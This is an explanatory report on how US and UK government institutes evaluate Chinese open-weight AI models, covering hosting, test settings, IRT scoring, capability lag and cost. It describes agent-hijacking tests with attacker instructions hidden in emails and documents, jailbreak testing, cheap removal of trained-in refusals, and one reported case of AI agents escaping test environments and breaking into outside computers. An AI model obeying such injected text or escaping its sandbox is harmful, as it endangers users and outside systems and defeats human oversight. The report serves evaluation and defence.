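# Government evaluations of a rival nation's open-weight AI models: how they are done and what gets published

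## What these evaluations are and why governments began publishing them

Since September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the United States Department of Commerce, has tested AI models from Chinese companies and published the results. By September 2026 it had published at least six reports, one of them jointly with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The reports cover how capable the models are, how easily an outsider can misuse them or turn them against their users, and how closely their answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). During 2026, the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks became the main subject. CAISI calls any model from a developer based in the People's Republic of China a PRC model.

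### Open weights and evaluations

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. Most of the best-known American models are closed-weight, meaning the file stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send their requests there. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file on a public site, where anyone can download, run and alter it. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM series) all distribute leading models this way.

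The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists several advantages of open weights for users. A company can run the model privately without sending data to the provider and adapt it to its own tasks, and no one else can change or withdraw it later. But open weights also remove most of the developer's tools for limiting misuse. The developer of a closed-weight model can monitor its use, filter requests, ban accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model, but none of these measures work on a copy that someone else controls. A downloaded model includes its model-level safeguards (refusals trained into the weights) but not its system-level safeguards (filters around the model). Users can often train the refusals away. A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the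 CCP put the cost of doing so at a few thousand dollars of computing.

An evaluation is a standardised test of a model. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, scores the responses by a fixed rule, and compares the score with those of other models. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must write the most powerful attack it can. The model can earn 16 marks per flaw for progress ranging from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes, and its score is the percentage of marks earned.

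Other tests measure what a model will do rather than what it can do. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking and counted how many the model answered. It then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. To test for agent hijacking, CAISI has the model act as an assistant with access to simulated email, calendar entries and documents, hides an attacker's instructions in that material, and checks whether the model follows them. To measure political bias, the evaluators ask a set of questions and record what share of the CCP's talking points the answers agree with. CAISI did this with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages, and found heavy censorship in Chinese and much less in the other three.

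With open weights, a government can do all this without asking anyone. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It sent nothing to Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not refuse the test or see CAISI's questions.

To test closed-weight models, by contrast, CAISI depends on the developers' goodwill. In spring 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let the government examine models before their public release. Cooperation can also give CAISI access that ordinary customers lack. When it compared the capabilities of GLM-5.2 with those of three American models, for example, it tested the American ones with their system-level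 safeguards switched off.

### The two institutes

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order of the Biden administration. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The Trump administration gave it its present name in June 2025, and Axios reported that people expected it to shift its focus from AI safety to speeding up AI. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's announcement of the first report on PRC models, describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and best practices, and as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

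CAISI's purpose changed less completely than its name. It kept testing American models for security risks and made more agreements with developers. But comparing a rival's models with American ones fits its brief to advance American leadership more obviously than it would have fit the role of a safety institute. That brief also gives CAISI an official interest in which country is ahead. This is a reason to look closely at how it measures the gap between the two countries, though it isn't evidence that the measurements are wrong.

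UK AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. During 2025 it tested open-weight models and kept the results internal. Its July 2026 analysis, which covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, was its first public account of how far such models trail the best closed ones. The institute says it is concerned about how long defenders have to prepare. Those with access to the strongest closed models have a head start until an open-weight model reaches the same level without the same safeguards. UK AISI estimated that head start at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Such an estimate is of little use unless the people who have to patch their systems know about it. The analysis compares open models with closed ones and does not treat the Chinese origin of both open models as significant.

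### What the Action Plan asked for

CAISI's written mandate to publish comes from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House issued on 23 July 2025. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan. One of them, in the full text archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of frontier models" from the PRC for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.

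The clause covers nothing else. It appears under a heading about free speech and American values, next to an instruction that federal agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, quoted the clause verbatim in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August 2026 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

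The Plan does not appear to call for publishing findings about capability or security, including in its wording on PRC models. One recommendation has CAISI, the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and the National Security Council "collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects", but does not mention the public. Another has NIST publish guidelines so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations, which concerns methods rather than results. According to a summary by ARI, an advocacy group, the national-security recommendations have CAISI lead evaluations of how powerful models might be misused, and urge assessments of foreign AI systems in American critical infrastructure. NIST's own summary also separates assessment from publication. It lists the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition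 and possible security vulnerabilities as things for CAISI to assess, and uses the word "publish" in a separate sentence.

According to NIST, the Plan directs CAISI to "conduct research and publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC". This version omits the words "as appropriate" and the restriction to talking points and censorship. A press officer may just have shortened the text, but the change turns a narrow instruction to publish on propaganda into a general one to publish on Chinese models. CAISI and its superiors chose to publish cyber and security results, which the Plan's wording on PRC models neither requires nor forbids.

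The administration wrote in the Plan that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that it wanted leading ones built on American values. Meanwhile, NIST counted a nearly 1,000 percent rise in downloads of China's DeepSeek models between January and September 2025. The two House committees, which asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere for documents, concluded in 2026 that American businesses of every size were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, adaptable and close to the best. Thousands of firms decide for themselves which models to use, and most have no security clearance or contact in Washington, so officials who want to influence them have to speak publicly.

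### The reports

| Model | Publisher | Tested | Published | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI | by September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | General ability (cyber included), cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, political bias, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | General ability (cyber included), political bias, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | General ability (cyber included), capability lag, cost |
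| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | completed 8 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 | General ability, cyber, agent hijacking, safeguards against cyber and biological misuse |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Cyber, including whether safeguards got in the way |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | by September 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Cyber |

Capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching some level of ability and a rival's model reaching it. It became the headline figure when CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

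Kimi K3 is a partial exception to the pattern of testing models that anyone can already download. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a few days before that deadline. The evaluators ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they labelled the results preliminary.

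The GLM-5.3 report is the source for the statement in the House committees' report that NIST had identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The weights reached Hugging Face on 28 August (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). CAISI's assessment followed on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic published their own tests twelve days later. By then a third government, Japan's, was working on the same models, and its AI Safety Institute published cyber evaluations of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3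 in October (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

Both of the 2025 reports cover political bias, the only topic on which the Action Plan asks for publication, but none of the 2026 reports do. Cyber capability became more prominent over the same period. It was one domain among several in 2025, had its own line beside overall ability in CAISI's (2026) summary of its GLM-5.2 findings, and was the reason for reporting on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In his August letter, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and asked whether it would test future PRC models for it. He also asked about press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments at all. The phrase "as appropriate" in the plan's publication clause probably allows CAISI not to publish on political bias, but it is still odd that CAISI now publishes mainly on cyber capability,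 which the clause doesn't mention.

Evaluators have also usually been careful about what they release on this subject. A dangerous-capability finding is a test result that shows how well a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The established practice is to give the details to the developer, who can repair the safeguards or delay the release, and to the officials who have to prepare for the consequences. Evaluators tell the public that the model reached a certain level, perhaps with a score, but withhold the prompts and the working attacks. CAISI followed part of this practice with GLM-5.2 when it described its private tests for hijacking and for cyber and biological misuse without releasing the questions. UK AISI was stricter in 2025 and published nothing about the open-weight models it had tested. The House committees put some of their material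 in a classified annex. The practice developed around closed-weight models, whose developers can still act on a private warning after release. Z.ai cannot recall the open weights of GLM-5.3, and anyone who reads an outline of what the model can do can download them and look for the details.

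## Getting hold of the model and setting up a fair test

An open-weight model is easy to get but harder to run well. A government evaluator downloads the same file as anyone else, without the developer's servers, software and working habits. The evaluator must supply these, and a mistake in any of them usually lowers the model's scores. The appendix to the GLM-5.2 report by CAISI, which NIST has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, describes most of the choices involved. CAISI's earlier and much shorter report on Kimi K2 Thinking referred readers to the first DeepSeek report for its methods.

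### Running the weights on private servers

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers with three types of Nvidia chip (the H200, B200 and B300) and did not use Z.ai's service or any other company that sells access to the model. vLLM's *GLM 5.2* (2026), a set of instructions from the makers of a widely used program for running models, recommends a single server with eight H200s, so running the model doesn't require a supercomputer.

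Keeping the questions secret matters most for private tests such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. PortBench is useful only as long as no developer can train a model on it. CAISI had less protection when it tested the American models, because it reached them through cloud services whose operators could in principle have logged the questions.

Private hosting also keeps the model the same throughout the test. A company that serves a model from its own machines can update it halfway through an evaluation, or recognise the evaluator's account and give it a better-behaved version. It can't do either to a copy on someone else's server, and a second laboratory that doubts the results can download the same file and repeat the work. Hosted services can also be unreliable. When METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, tested models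 from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, it had trouble giving one Qwen model more room to work because the service kept failing.

Evaluators can also use a private copy to tell where a behaviour comes from. CAISI ran the weights in 2025 without any of DeepSeek's external filters, so the censorship it found had to be in the model itself, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* pointed out.

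But many people use the hosted product, and a test of the weights alone misses any filters the developer adds to it. CAISI warns that tests of the Z.ai or DeepSeek services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Its findings on what GLM-5.2 refuses apply to a company that runs the model itself. They may be wrong for a Z.ai customer, because a hosting company can add both filters against hacking requests and censorship.

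Anyone who hosts a model with hacking skills must also isolate it from other people's systems. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that AI agents escaped from several developers' and researchers' test environments in 2026 and broke into outside computers.

### Settings that can make a model look weak

GLM-5.2 comes in an FP16 version, which stores each weight in 16 bits, and an FP8 version, which uses 8 bits and so halves the memory needed but rounds every number. CAISI tested the FP8 version because Z.ai appeared to serve it to its own users, according to a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. The test therefore used roughly the model that customers get, which may perform slightly below GLM-5.2's best, though the loss is probably very small. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 W4AFP8* (2026), a page for a still more compressed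 version, reports 90.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with a published 91.2 percent for GLM-5.2.

CAISI followed the developer's recommendations for most other settings. These settings control how much text the model can take in at once, how long its answers can be, how random its word choices are, and how long it reasons before answering. An evaluator who reduced the reasoning to save money would be testing a weaker version of the model. In the model card for GLM-5.3, the page of notes that accompanies the weights, Z.ai lists three levels of reasoning effort and recommends the highest for anyone reproducing its benchmark scores.

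The wording of a prompt can change a model's score. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, then an exact answer, then a confidence score between 0 and 100 percent. GLM-5.2 came within about two points of the best result on each of three competition-level benchmarks with this prompt, but scored 5–10% lower without it. Even a 5% drop would have put it last of the five models compared on all three. CAISI does not explain the effect. Without the prompt, the marking software may have failed to find some correct answers, in which case part of the drop would not reflect the model's mathematical ability. It is also unclear from the appendix whether the American models received the same prompt.

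Many of the harder tests need agent software, often called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. CAISI mostly used one simple agent for every model, the ReAct agent in Inspect, a testing toolkit from UK AISI. With this agent, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it finishes or runs out of budget. For ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, CAISI adjusted the agent to resemble the benchmark's official one.

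Using the same agent for every model removes one difference between them, but the agent may still suit some models better than others. Developers choose agents to fit the task. According to its notes on Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* page, Z.ai used the OpenHands agent with specially written instructions for one programming benchmark and a different agent for another. Z.ai also reported separate results under two harnesses for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, according to Hugging Face's *Add Terminal-Bench 2.1 evaluation results*.

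CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in prompts, agent software and budgets. So it is reasonable to compare GLM-5.2's 75.3 percent with the 87.1 percent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored in the same report, but much less safe to compare it with a figure from another company's announcement.

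### How long a model may work

Agents can work on a task for hours, so evaluators set a limit, usually in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified and 1 million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles. It used the same limits for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The weighting is there because an agent rereads its whole history at every step, and the rereading soon dwarfs what it writes. Each token of output counts in full, each token of new input counts as 0.23, and every token of input, repeats included, adds another 0.02:

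weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent that had written 400,000 tokens, read 1 million different tokens and processed 18.5 million tokens in all would have used 400,000 + 230,000 + 370,000 = 1 million weighted tokens. The weights are close to the relative prices that companies charge. CAISI's DeepSeek V4 report lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.4 mini as $4.50 per million tokens of output, $0.75 for new input and $0.075 for input already stored by the system.

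If the token limit is too low, a slow but able model fails tasks that it would have finished with more tokens. To check for this, UK AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, to see which closed models the open ones matched. It then ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open models still matched the same closed models. METR gave the DeepSeek and Qwen models between 2 and 8 million tokens per run and expected little gain from a higher limit for all but one of them.

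But the same number of tokens costs different amounts on different models. UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. 日本時事新聞 reports that in tests by Japan's AI Safety Institute, GLM-5.3 used more tokens than either of the two models tested alongside it to reach the first scoring level of ExploitBench, yet it cost an average of $3.70 per task, against $7.26 for Opus 4.8. A token limit is a sensible way to compare ability, but it understates what a criminal with a few hundred dollars could do with the cheaper models, which could run for longer on the same money.

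### Checking the set-up against known scores

To check that it had configured GLM-5.2 properly, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition). If the servers had been cutting answers short, or rounding to FP8 had seriously degraded the model, CAISI's scores should have been clearly lower than Z.ai's. CAISI reports that it reproduced Z.ai's scores. On GPQA-Diamond, it measured 91.4 percent, with a standard error of two points, compared with Z.ai's 91.2 percent.

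The check works well for short questions. But neither test requires the model to operate tools or keep track of its work over hundreds of steps, so an error in the agent software could go unnoticed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI mentions only GPQA-Diamond. Z.ai had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2 at the time of CAISI's report, so CAISI had nothing to reproduce in the area where a wrong result could do the most harm.

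Japan's AI Safety Institute had trouble with this in October 2026, when it tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, while the older GLM-5.2 had scored 2.80. Other testers had reported that the new model was much better at writing attacks, so the institute checked the logs. In 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades its attacks, so it got no points for anything it wrote. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4 percent of the exchanges.

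The institute then changed three settings at once: whether the software sent earlier reasoning back to the model, whether it kept newly received reasoning in the running record, and whether it explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, more than thirteen times the first result and above Opus 4.8's 5.22. GLM-5.2's average also rose, from 2.80 to 3.37. Because the institute made the changes together, it could not tell how much each had contributed.

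The developer's own figure is a useful check here. Z.ai had reported about 8.70 for GLM-5.3, which is close to the corrected average and far from 0.61. CAISI's figure was higher, at about 9.8, but CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one.

The episode also affected a score the institute had already published. On 2 October it had reported 2.80 for GLM-5.2 and concluded that the ability to write advanced attacks had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The corrected score of 3.37 doesn't overturn this conclusion for GLM-5.2, which still trailed Opus 4.8. But if the institute had published its first result for GLM-5.3, it would have told defenders that the new model was nearly harmless.

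The corrected Japanese result for GLM-5.2 is 21.0 percent of the available marks, close to CAISI's 21.4 percent. UK AISI and CAISI jointly reported 24 percent for the same model on the same benchmark and did not explain the difference. A gap of two or three points between models scored in different reports is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

Almost all these errors make a model look weaker than it is, since a wrong setting is unlikely to let it write a working attack that it otherwise couldn't. Limited effort has the same effect. METR spent roughly one working day trying to get good results out of each Chinese model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and warned that better agent software might get better results. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, because it didn't try to improve their performance. An institute whose government hopes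 to be ahead could easily stop looking for mistakes once the rival's score seems low enough. CAISI's use of Z.ai's mathematics prompt is some evidence that it didn't do this with GLM-5.2, since the prompt brought the Chinese model level with the American ones.

### Safeguards off for ability, on for misuse

CAISI tested the abilities of the American models (Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) with their filters off. Otherwise a blocked request would have counted as a failed task, and the score would have reflected the developer's restrictions as well as the model's ability. For the hijacking and misuse tests, CAISI used the public versions, filters included, to find out how much help an attacker could get. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters in both kinds of test, as it would for anyone who downloads it.

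In the report, CAISI uses ExploitBench to test both ability and safeguards. On the ability test, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. For the safeguards test, CAISI took ten of the tasks and counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before the model or its filters stopped the work, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

CAISI measured ability using a version of GPT-5.5 without the filters that come with a subscription, so its higher scores don't show that an ordinary subscription would be more useful to an attacker than GLM-5.2. The safeguard results don't measure skill, because filters that stop an American model after a few messages would make it look less able than GLM-5.2.

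CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained-in refusals in place. It calls its misuse results a lower bound because it did not test a copy with the refusals removed. The refusals probably had little effect on the ability scores, at least on ExploitBench, where the model did not refuse the tasks.

### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were out

UK AISI and CAISI could not host Kimi K3 themselves for their joint assessment, and they do not say who did or why the arrangement limited their choice of tests. Presumably they had to use a service run by Moonshot or one of its partners. If so, they lost many of the advantages CAISI had when testing GLM-5.2, including certainty that the developer could not see the questions or change the model.

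Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, and it has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models, which draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The assessment mentions no reproduction check. It reports that Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped the model from attempting an attack. The host is unknown, so this result may cover filters on Moonshot's service or only the refusals trained into the weights. The American models again ran with their filters off.

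Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights. TechInformed reported that the licence lets organisations run the model internally without special conditions. The model is very large to host, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes if stored at 8 bits each. UK AISI had already said in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once it could get the weights.

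## Measuring how far the rival's models lag

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 percent of the problems in one mathematics competition, 74 percent of the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified and 32 percent of the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond. An average of these figures would mean little, because the tests differ in difficulty and a rise from 40 to 45 percent is not the same achievement as a rise from 90 to 95. To get one number per model, CAISI used item response theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, based on which models solved which tasks.

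### From right and wrong answers to a score

In the version CAISI uses, every model i has an ability θᵢ and every task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises its success rate to 73 percent, and two more units raise it to 88 percent. Statisticians call this the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL, because it describes each task with one number, its difficulty. More complex versions add a number for how sharply a task separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and another for lucky guesses. CAISI says it chose 1PL because it is simple and predicts well.

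The abilities and difficulties aren't known beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only the best models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. The models don't all have to be run on the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them. For instance, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles and used the fit to estimate the 32 percent. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

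The scores are easier to read as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the 1PL model the odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is the same for every task. CAISI stretches the scale so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds, as in the Elo ratings of chess players. One unit of θ is then about 174 points, and

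ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

Only differences count, since adding 500 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

On this scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Suppose V4 Pro solves a task half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 leads by 199 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(199/400), or about 3.14. Its chance of solving the same task is therefore 3.14 / 4.14, or 76 percent. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14.1 to 1 and its chance is 93 percent.

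The same leads produce different gaps in success rates on harder and easier tasks. If V4 Pro solves a hard task 10 percent of the time, the statistical model predicts that Opus 4.6 will solve it 26 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 61 percent. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 95 percent of the time, both American models should solve it more than 98 percent of the time, and an evaluator would need very many such tasks to tell the three apart.

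These predictions hold for single tasks, not for a whole benchmark. V4 Pro solved 46 percent of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is close to half. But Opus 4.6 solved 63 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent, well short of the predicted 76 and 93 percent. A benchmark includes some tasks that all three models solve easily and others that all three almost always fail. On those tasks, greater ability makes little difference to the average.

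### From a score to "about 8 months behind"

CAISI measures the lag by plotting each model's IRT score against its release date and identifying the frontier models, those that beat every earlier model from the same country. It then fits one straight line through the American frontier models and another through the Chinese ones, starting from OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model built to reason at length before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which CAISI put at roughly eight months in May 2026. Comparing V4 Pro with a single model gave the same answer, since V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

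A straight line assumes that a country's best models gain the same number of points every month. If the two lines have different slopes, the lag varies over the period. The slopes seem to have differed in May, when The Decoder, a technology news site, described CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. The lines are also based on the few models that set records, so one strong release can change their slopes.

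CAISI can draw the Chinese line only through models it has tested. Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI's first round of tests, in 2025, left out DeepSeek's newer V3.2. If CAISI missed a model that outscored all earlier Chinese models, the Chinese line would be too low and the lag would look longer than it is.

The statistical error in V4 Pro's own score affects the estimated lag much less than the choice of tasks, which can change the estimate from eight months to two. CAISI gives the score a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 scored near 800 when it appeared in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in April 2026, the American frontier gained about 54 points a month on average, so 28 points correspond to about two weeks of progress.

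### Why DeepSeek's own results looked better

DeepSeek's technical report placed V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI did not dispute the numbers, but objected that DeepSeek had chosen tests that suited the model.

Many of CAISI's results agree with DeepSeek's. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, OpenAI's set of olympiad and research-level science problems. It was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond and five behind on SWE-Bench Verified, so these benchmarks alone would suggest that the two models are nearly equal.

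The other three benchmarks in CAISI's table did not appear in DeepSeek's report. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on PortBench, compared with 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 14 on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out benchmarks, meaning that their questions are private. CAISI wrote PortBench, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, owns ARC-AGI-2. The foundation calls the part that CAISI used "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. A leak would probably have helped the American models more, since V4 Pro was the only model that CAISI ran on its own servers.

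CAISI's results can't separate two possible explanations for the pattern, because they include only two held-out tests, each measuring a different skill. The more obvious explanation is that V4 Pro had seen public test questions, or close copies of them, during training. The other is that the model is weaker at long tasks with many steps and at unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, whether or not the questions are secret. V4 Pro's good result on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test with many steps, fits the first explanation better, but its bad result on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is also public, counts against it. The distinction may not matter much to a buyer, because either problem would make the model do worse than expected on new work.

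### Results for the other models

CAISI's 2025 reports compared models one benchmark at a time and did not estimate a lag in months. NIST said that in the first report, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks. The difference on general knowledge was tiny, with V3.1 scoring 89.0 percent and Opus 4 scoring 90.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

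CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It still trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were already several months old, on software and cyber tasks that require a model to act as an agent. It had caught up on one of the two mathematics tests, scoring 93.1 percent on problems from a Stanford tournament, compared with 91.8 percent for GPT-5.

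The table gives each Chinese model's score in percent, followed in brackets by the best score among the American models CAISI listed beside it.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | GPQA-Diamond | OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.8 (66.7) | 79.3 (86.9) | 77.6 (91.9) | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2 (66.7) | 83.8 (86.9) | 84.3 (91.9) | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 (81) | 90 (96) | 97 (100) | 44 (78) |
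| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 (89.6) | 91.4 (95.5) | 98.6 (100) | 41.7 (80.1) |

V4 Pro scored higher on the three public benchmarks than GPT-5 did in the 2025 tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 63.0 percent, 11 points less than V4 Pro. The comparison is rough because CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations. Still, if V4 Pro is only about as capable as GPT-5, the harder tests of hacking, program rewriting and abstract puzzles must have lowered its overall rating.

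CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. Z.ai, the model's developer, had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The detailed scores give little support for the idea that China gained two months between April and June. GLM-5.2 has a clear advantage over V4 Pro only in cybersecurity. On the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the two models score within about two points of each other, and V4 Pro is slightly ahead on PortBench.

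CAISI had also changed the tests. The July report bases the overall score on 15 benchmarks, which no longer include ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test in the May table. V4 Pro had done poorly on ARC-AGI-2, so some of the apparent progress may come from dropping a test on which Chinese models were weak.

### What the models cost to use

A model that lags by half a year may still be worth buying if it is cheap enough. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek had no cost advantage. One American reference model performed about as well as the best DeepSeek model across 13 benchmarks and cost 35 percent less on average.

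In May 2026, the comparison instead favored V4 Pro. To choose an American model to compare it with, CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. This left only GPT-5.4 mini, a small model with an ability score of 749 against V4 Pro's 800. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini.

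Comparing the cost of using V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini requires token counts as well as price lists. At the developers' prices, V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, somewhat less for output, and about a fifth as much for input already stored by the service. Stored input adds up over an agent's many steps. An agent that writes 400,000 tokens, reads 1 million new ones and rereads 17.5 million from storage would cost about $3.39 with V4 Pro and $3.86 with GPT-5.4 mini. Rereading accounts for 25 cents of the first total and $1.31 of the second. If V4 Pro needed 15 percent more tokens to do the same job, it would cost more than GPT-5.4 mini.

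CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This keeps the comparison like for like but leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers also pay. It excluded PortBench because CAISI's cost method could not yet handle partial marks, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. The figures use the developers' own prices, but a company that runs V4 Pro on its own machines pays for servers and staff instead.

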